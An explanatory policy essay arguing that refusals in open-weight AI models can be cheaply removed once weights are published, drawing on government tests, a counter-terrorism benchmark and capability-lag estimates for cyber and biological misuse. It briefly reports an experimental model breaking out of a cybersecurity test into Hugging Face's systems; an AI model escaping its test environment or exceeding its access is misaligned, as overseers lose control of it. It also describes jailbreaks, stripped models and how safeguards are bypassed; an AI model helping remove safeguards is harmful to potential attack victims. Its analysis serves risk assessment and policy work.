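# Open-weight AI models and the limits of refusal training as a barrier to weapons misuse

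## The argument and its terms

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model, though its training data and code are usually not released. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor, change or withdraw it. Companies generally train both kinds to decline requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and much of current AI policy relies on that training and on companies' other protections. Once a company has published a model's weights, however, anyone who has them can remove the refusals. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, concludes that powerful open models expose the limits of any safety policy that depends on developers staying in control. Two larger claims build on that observation.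 One is that rules based on company safeguards fail for released models, and the other is that governments should therefore bind one another by treaty.

Chinese companies publish most of the capable open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. Hall cites a Mozilla count for August 2026 in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Western companies release weights too. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first such release since 2019.

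### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in a network of simple calculating units affects another. The program converts a user's text into numbers, passes them through the network layer by layer to produce the next fragment of text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. The model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain questions are both stored in the same file of weights.

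OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models, lists the larger model at 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI compressed it into a 60.8-gibibyte file, about the size of a big video game, and it runs on a single high-end processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

Publishing the weights means putting that file where anyone can download it. People often loosely call the released model "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, that most such releases leave out the training code and data, and that some carry restrictive licences. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the model's capabilities are in the weights.

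A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version because outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI had no way to withdraw. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but other copies remain on private machines, where the developer cannot see what anyone does with them. A closed model's weights would be in much the same position if they were stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

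The same freedom makes these models useful. Researchers can study their inner workings, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and small teams can adapt a model to a language that no large company serves. Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall reports that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops closed models and has concerns about released ones, but he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and writes that his company has never advocated a ban (Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*).

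### How refusal training works

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text. During this stage, called pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge, including whatever the text contains about pathogens, toxic chemicals or software flaws. Refusal training comes afterwards and makes the model decline harmful requests, but it leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to handle risky requests. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate example answers. The model then writes its own answers, an automated grader scores them against a written policy, and further training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In an older version of the method, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused or complied. That worked for openly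 malicious requests but less well for requests with an unclear purpose, which are common in biology and computer security.

OpenAI's newer version, which the company used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead of guessing at the user's intent. The grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

The reward multiplies the scores for helpfulness and safety, so a fully unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45, less than a perfectly safe answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness. The model therefore learns to give general, non-operational answers on sensitive subjects, and to refuse outright only when even a partial answer would break the policy. "Refusal training" here covers both versions, because both shape what the model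 will write and neither removes what it learned in pretraining. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers from The Counterfactual, describes such training as behavioural, "not epistemic".

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining text. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI filtered out harmful material for gpt-oss, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and later trained the model to refuse.

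### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Refusal training and the absence of dangerous knowledge are model-level safeguards, which are properties of the weights and so are copied with them. System-level safeguards, such as input filters, account checks and monitoring teams, operate around the model and exist only where someone runs them.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, measured how much safer its official service is than the model alone. On the service, a program compares each user message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, a second model checks the exchange against safety standards, and the service can retract the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports results on 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English. This outer system reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised the share of questions rejected outright from 5.6% to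 27.3%. The questions covered discrimination, ethics and privacy as well as crime, so the results are weak evidence about weapons. They do give a rough estimate of the protection lost when someone downloads R1, since the outer system stays on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek recommends that others who offer the model as a service build a similar system. OpenAI likewise notes that some businesses using gpt-oss will have to recreate the protections in OpenAI's own products, but a person planning an attack has no reason to add such protections.

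Users can also bypass the safeguards of closed models. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of widely applicable ways to do so in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the developer of a closed model can repair the model for every user at once.

### Rules for companies and duties between states

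Developer-based governance means rules or promises that prevent misuse by requiring companies to test, guard and, if necessary, withhold their models. A company names a capability it considers worrying, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests each new model against that threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company adds safeguards such as tighter security around the weights, filters, and closer monitoring of users. If those would not be enough, it delays the model or keeps it in house, as Anthropic did when it held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). Bengio and colleagues call such arrangements "if-then commitments". Most are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

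A binding state obligation is a duty that a government owes to other states under international law. One example is the ban on biological weapons, which 189 countries have joined. The term excludes company pledges, joint summit statements without legal force, and purely national rules, however strict. A government that requires safety tests at home or restricts exports of advanced chips can drop either rule without breaking a promise to another state. A binding obligation is not necessarily enforced. The biological weapons ban has no independent inspection body to check compliance, as Prior (2026) complains in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

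### The argument in seven steps

The argument concerns biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack of any of these types as a credible concern. Nuclear and radiological weapons come up only in passing, mostly because company policies often group them with chemical and biological weapons as CBRN. The argument does not cover fraud, fake imagery or political manipulation, for which people also use released models.

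The argument mainly concerns attackers who would gain an ability from a model's release that they could not build for themselves. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, calls them "malicious non-State actors". A powerful government that trains its own models is a different problem. Amodei ranks it above all others and says that it is the same problem whether or not the models have open weights.

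With that scope, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, describes the removal as quick and cheap.

2. Released models are capable enough to matter. One measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Hedlin cites the institute's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills. Another is the worst-case test, in which a developer, before release, deliberately removes a model's safeguards, trains up its dangerous skills and then sees what it can do.

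3. Released models add to what attackers could do anyway. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task because they have the model. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already allow. The two can come apart: a model may give a novice a good deal of uplift over a search engine and still add almost no marginal risk, if an equally able model has been available for months.

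4. Nothing else built into the weights fills the gap. The property at issue is tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a model-level safeguard withstands before the blocked capability or behaviour returns. It is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so that a developer can hope only to make the work burdensome.

5. So rules that rest on developer safeguards fail for released models. The claim covers what happens after publication. Before it, a developer can still decide to keep the weights, and a rule can still tell it to.

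6. Single governments cannot close the gap alone. A file that one country forbids its companies to publish may appear on a server in another. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that national export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

7. So states should bind themselves by treaty.

Steps (1) to (4) are claims of fact, and (5) needs all of them. If a reader gave each an 80% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. They are probably not independent, since a more capable model will tend to add more to an attacker's chances, and that would raise the figure somewhat. Whether a step is true can also change over time, so one that was false of the models of 2024 may be true of those of 2026.

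A reader may accept either conclusion (5) or (7) without the other. Someone could agree that company safeguards fail after release but prefer national measures to a treaty, such as the mandatory safety testing and chip export controls that Amodei favours, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026). Someone else might also accept (6) but doubt that any restriction will work. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that limits on American developers would be unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Someone with that view might focus on defences that do not depend on the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A reader might instead reject (5), trusting that careful filtering of training data will keep the dangerous knowledge out of released models, but still want a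 treaty that obliges every government to require this filtering of its own companies.

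## Why refusals do not hold once weights are published

Step 1 of the argument is that anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. Testing this requires separating a model's capability from its disposition. Capability is how well the model performs when it attempts a task, such as how often its chemistry is right or how far it gets into a computer network. Disposition is which tasks it will attempt, for whom, and for what stated reasons. Whether a model refuses a question does not show whether it could answer it correctly.

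Refusal training mostly changes how a model tends to respond and leaves its knowledge from pretraining largely intact, though training that changes one can slightly affect the other. Casper and colleagues note that developers find such knowledge hard to remove or rewrite.

Capability and robustness to attack also vary separately from model to model. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. It found almost no relation, with differences in capability accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI's explanation is that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

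The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures capability and disposition in separate experiments. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which concerns a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards when testing what those models could do, and left them on when testing what the public would get. Its test on sensitive biology questions measures whether a model complied and how much detail it gave. Because the test does not check whether the answers were right, a bad result shows the model's disposition but not the accuracy of its biology.

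### An invented example

A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that

usable help = share of answers that are correct × share of requests answered

and take three models whose numbers are invented for illustration. Removing the refusals raises the share of requests answered to 100% and, for now, leaves accuracy alone.

| Invented model | Answers that are correct | Requests answered, refusals intact | Usable help before | Usable help after |
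|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and strict | 80% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Capable and lenient | 80% | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| Weak and strict | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |

Removing refusals makes both strict models 20 times more useful to an attacker, but the weak one is still wrong nine times out of ten. The lenient model gains much less, because it was already answering most requests. So the harm done by removing refusals depends on how capable the model is and how much it was refusing beforehand.

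The formula is crude because it assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it refuses as on the ones it answers. That may well be false, since the refused requests are likely to include some of the hardest. The formula also treats every correct answer as equally useful, but an attacker may need one particular answer far more than a hundred others.

### How easily the refusals come off

Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI, which both test models for their governments, agree that refusal training is easy to remove. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* described removal as quick and cheap in August 2025. The institute took the same view in its December report, and in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* called refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with access to the weights. CAISI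 adds that refusals are easy to remove once a user runs a model on a private machine, however well the model resists clever prompting. CAISI therefore treats its own results, which come from prompting alone, as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Bengio and colleagues also find that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. They note that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, but they worry about the few who are highly motivated.

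Not all of these expert judgements rest on new experiments. CAISI, for example, did not test any models with their built-in safeguards removed. Better evidence comes from what people have already done. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The skill this requires is therefore less reassuring, because an unskilled user can download one of the modified models. Adapting a model for harmless work can also weaken its refusals unintentionally.

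Step 1 is therefore about as well supported as any factual claim in the argument, but it concerns only refusals. Removing them cannot restore knowledge that a developer kept out of the training text. Step 4 addresses whether such gaps last.

In computer security, there are often few refusals to remove. AISI reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models' cyber skills. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations even before its weights were published. Models probably comply partly because defenders do much of the same work as attackers, so a request with no stated purpose looks legitimate. For cyber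 attacks, these models therefore resemble the lenient one in the table, and removing their refusals makes less difference than it would in biology, where developers have tried harder to make models refuse.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Few public tests have compared models stripped of their refusals with ordinary ones. One that did is the pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, launched in July 2026 with the press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each prompt asked for help with some terrorist activity. The testers asked once, in English, and did not follow up or try again after a refusal.

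The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the material anyway, so a grader who read only the first sentence would have overestimated their safety. About a third of all responses gave help that a web search would not easily find. If all of that help came from the 43% that were not full refusals, roughly three in four of those responses were of some use to an attacker.

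The models complied 17% of the time when a prompt gave an openly harmful reason, and 42% of the time when the same request was framed as research with its technical content unchanged. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, so the increase came entirely from a weaker disposition to refuse. Refusal training alone seems unlikely to fix this, because a model cannot verify who is asking or why.

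Two of the 27 were open-weight models that outsiders had stripped of their safety training and posted for others to download. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

Among the rest, openness did not predict behaviour. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. This is a fair reason to think that open weights are not the problem for ordinary users, since someone who downloads Falcon3 and leaves it unmodified gets a careful model. But the ranking describes models as their developers released them, and Falcon3's refusals offer no protection against someone who removes them first. Claude's users cannot try this because they have no access to its weights.

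The pilot covered only 26 of about 150 types of misuse on the organisation's list, and many of those, such as knife attacks and buying firearms, fall outside the biological, chemical and cyber attacks that the argument concerns. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Only two of the 27 models were stripped, which is a small sample, and including them probably lowers the average refusal rate by a few percentage points. A compliance rate of 100% means that a model answered every request, but it doesn't measure how good the answers were.

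Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. That seems right for the unmodified models, since a real attacker would rephrase refused requests and keep trying. It matters less for the models with their refusals removed, which already answered nearly everything.

### What closed models share, and what they do not

Safeguards on closed models fail too. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Bengio and colleagues mention a public contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train models to resist the attacks they know of, and attackers then find others.

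The effort required has increased a great deal, though, at least where developers have tried. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to forbidden biology questions, using a publicly known weakness. On the newer one, the same result took more than seven hours and a new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. These figures come from biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. In other areas, AISI found that basic, widely known tricks worked on some closed systems.

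It also found that the safeguards on open-weight models could be broken about as quickly as those on less well-defended closed models. So on the day of release, a poorly defended closed model may be no harder to misuse than an open-weight one. Closed models whose developers have spent heavily on protection are much harder to misuse, because much of that spending goes on system-level safeguards.

There are other ways around a closed model's safeguards. Some companies let paying customers train a closed model further on their own data without giving them the weights, and AISI warns that this access can introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix. Thieves might also take the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would lack a company's legal and commercial reasons for caution, and the stolen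 model would probably be more capable than any available to download. Open-weight models can also make closed ones less safe, because an attacker can study a released model at leisure for flaws that a similar closed model shares.

The developer of a closed model still has more ways to respond when something goes wrong than the developer of an open-weight model. An expert who spends seven hours attacking a closed model generates seven hours of traffic that the company can notice, and it can then ban the account, fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Someone running the weights on their own hardware can fail as many times as necessary without anyone knowing. AISI suggests that the developer of an open-weight model can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. But the developer cannot make anyone switch, and a person planning an attack has a reason to keep the old model.

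The irreversibility of release matters more because a model can become more useful afterwards. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software tools around a leading model, without retraining it, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Anyone could make similar improvements around a released model long after its developer judged it safe to publish, so that judgement has to hold for later tools too.

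Time also helps defenders, who can, for instance, repair the software that an older model is able to attack. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Strong safeguards on the most capable closed models can lengthen that period even if every safeguard eventually fails. A developer that publishes the weights of an equally capable model gives up most of that delay.

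### Damaged models and expensive hardware

There are two practical objections to step 1, or at least to its importance. The first is that removing refusals can damage a model. Stripped copies sometimes perform measurably worse than the originals, and the damage may affect behaviour unrelated to refusing.

If stripping the refusals from the capable, strict model in the invented example cuts its accuracy from 80% to 70%, the loss hardly matters for single questions, where usable help still rises from 4% to 70%. It matters much more for long tasks. If a job has ten steps and the model must get each one right without correction, its chance of finishing is about 3%, compared with about 11% (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times) if stripping did no damage. With its refusals intact, the model would almost certainly have refused at one of the steps. An attacker who can recognise and correct mistakes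 would do better, but a novice often cannot. The damage might therefore protect somewhat against novices, the people the model would otherwise help most. Developers cannot rely on this, because the amount of damage varies and whoever strips a model can try again.

The other objection is cost. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Compressed to the same degree, it would need about 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and few individuals own that much hardware.

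People who don't own the hardware needed to run these models can rent it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from a public site and loading them onto cloud servers, and commercial services already host such models for paying customers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Those prices are for ordinary versions on services with many users, and a person who rented a whole cluster alone would pay far more. But a business that hosted a model with its refusals removed could spread the expense across its customers, who would need no hardware or skill. Costs are also likely to fall, since developers have been able to build models of any given ability more and more cheaply.

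A very large model may still have a system-level safeguard after release, because its host can see what customers ask for and cut them off if it chooses to. A host in a permissive country might choose not to, but it would still have payment records and a physical location that authorities could investigate. Authorities have no such leads when someone runs a smaller model on a laptop.

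## How close released models are to the frontier

Removing a model's refusals gives someone only the abilities the model already has. Step 2 of the argument holds that released models are now capable enough for this to matter. Testers usually compare them with the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. AISI has tracked cyber skills since 2023, and the frontier models in its tests have always been closed. Developers consider some of these closed models dangerous enough to need special protection. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models handle hazardous biology questions, reports that Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model might plausibly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An open-weight model that matched either one would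 have roughly the abilities that a company thought it needed to guard.

### The main releases since 2024

In mid-2024 the leading open-weight model was Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, with up to 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek published V3 that December and R1 a month later, and Chinese companies have made most of the strongest open-weight models since. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country.

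Western companies have also kept publishing weights. Google followed gpt-oss with Gemma 4 in April 2026, whose 31-billion-parameter version is far smaller than the leading Chinese models. In the summer of 2026, according to Hedlin, the American start-up Thinking Machines released an open-weight model and Meta released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal device. In their October round-up of new models, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe Western open models as striking back.

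The newest major release is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model on 24 October 2026 and said it had removed cyber-related material from its training data while keeping general coding skills. The full weights were out by late November, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from People's Daily Online, called the model the largest open model in the world.

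The table below lists the main releases with a finding about each. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises, on which the closed model Claude Opus 4 scored 47%. The DeepSeek V3 figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The GLM 5.3 figure comes from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI.

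| Model | Weights published | Developer | Country | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Meta | US | Predates CAISI |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | China | *How far behind is open-source AI?*: 9.8 months behind closed models, the widest gap on record |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek | China | CAISI: 17% on Cybench |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | OpenAI | US | CAISI: 50% on Cybench |
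| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Moonshot AI | China | CAISI: 40% on Cybench, but the most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | DeepSeek | China | CAISI: level with GPT-5, about eight months older |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Z.ai | China | CAISI: level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Moonshot AI | China | UK AISI and CAISI: ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber, far behind the best American models |
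| GLM 5.3 | By September 2026 | Z.ai | China | Epoch AI: built working attacks from published security fixes |
| Muse Glimmer | By September 2026 | Meta | US | Hedlin: small enough for a personal device |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Moonshot AI | China | Moonshot's own account: cyber ability deliberately reduced |

### How testers measure the lag

To say that one model is eight months behind another, a tester needs a common scale of ability and a set of release dates. CAISI borrows its scale from the statistics of school examinations, treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

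*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit a large grid of results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI reports ability in points, much like a chess rating, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and about 39% of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time.

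CAISI estimates the capability lag by plotting each model's score against its release date and finding when American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The estimate gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber skills and uses a more direct comparison. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded novice to requiring ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months before it. AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks, where an attack requires many steps in a row. GLM-5.2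 got about as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models.

### Why the estimates differ

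On Epoch AI's general index of ability, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of task that models can finish, based on how long the task would take a person. *How far behind are open models?* measures it with 17 sets of test tasks, eight private and nine public.

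| Source | Estimated lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields |
| CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | GLM-5.2, by release dates of comparable models |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | Average on a general index |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months | Length of task |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 and 3.4 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, general index |
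| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months, or 4 to 6 | Private tests, or public ones |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, estimates of the lag behind the frontier range from about two months to eight. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched closed models that were two months old, but CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% against 78% on a private software test. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions sometimes end up in its training data, so a good public score may overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. CAISI also committed to its list of tests in advance, which makes it harder to suspect it of picking the ones where Chinese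 models do badly.

The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, just above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is about eight months if measured from the release of GPT-5 and five if measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science newsletter, calls Epoch's own definition generous. The scores are also uncertain by several points in either direction, and a few points can amount to months of lag.

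The gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest just after a strong open release and grows again with the next closed one, which makes it hard to say whether open models are catching up. AISI's cyber figures suggest that they are. But Epoch's average has risen from three months in an earlier estimate to four, and *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek R1. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends fitted to a small number of models rarely hold that long.

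For step 2, the estimates that put released models further behind the frontier probably deserve more weight, because a real attack resembles a long, unfamiliar task more than a public test. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair working range, and AISI gave the same range in December 2025 based on outside data.

### What the government tests found

A lag measures how old a model's abilities are but not what someone could do with them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives some evidence of the latter. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, both overall and on cyber tasks. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser and scores the attacks it builds from them. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

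CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's cyber refusals further. The model still refused most openly malicious requests when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but it worked on exploit-building tasks for up to 300 turns without refusing.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, although it was more cautious than the other Chinese models in the test. The test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2's answers are accurate enough to help anyone.

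Kimi K3 came out a month later, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its cyber skills before Moonshot published the weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (slightly higher than in CAISI's earlier test). The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target, the most serious result, on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so on 20 on average.

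The two institutes then gave Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. TechInformed notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is less than halfway in difficulty. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

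Even a success rate of one in ten is a concern, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 20 attempts on similar networks would give an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the owner. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that an attack could succeed. The result therefore probably overstates the risk to companies with a competent security team and is about right for those without one.

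Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of this, so the evidence on cyber attacks supports a limited form of step 2. The best released models can do real damage to poorly defended targets, but the best closed models are still much more capable.

### Dating an open match for Claude Opus 4

The lag estimates can also give a rough date for when open-weight models reached a level that a company had considered dangerous. Anthropic activated its stronger weapons safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model could help a novice to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. Adding the lags to that date gives the following:

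- 4 months (Epoch AI, and the low end of AISI's range): late September 2025
- 7 months (the high end of AISI's range): late December 2025
- 8 months (CAISI): late January 2026
- 10 months (the high end for private tests): late March 2026

Later test results provide a check on these lags. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, slightly more than the 143.4 of Claude Opus 4, which had come out only two months earlier. The gap was this short partly because Opus 4 did not lead the index. OpenAI's o3 had scored higher in April, and the lags measure the distance to the leading model.

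CAISI's results suggest a later date. In November 2025 it compared Kimi K2 Thinking with Claude Opus 4, among others. Kimi scored higher on graduate-level science questions (84% to 79%) and in mathematics, but lower on practical software work (56% to 67%) and on attacking web software (51% to 67%). By April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached the level of GPT-5, which had roughly equalled or beaten Opus 4 on every test in CAISI's comparison. Anyone could therefore download a general match for Claude Opus 4 by April 2026, and possibly as early as July 2025.

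This does not mean that a match in biology appeared at the same time. Anthropic was worried about weapons, and none of the lags above comes from tests of the biology an attacker would need. AISI states that its cyber results support no inference about other abilities.

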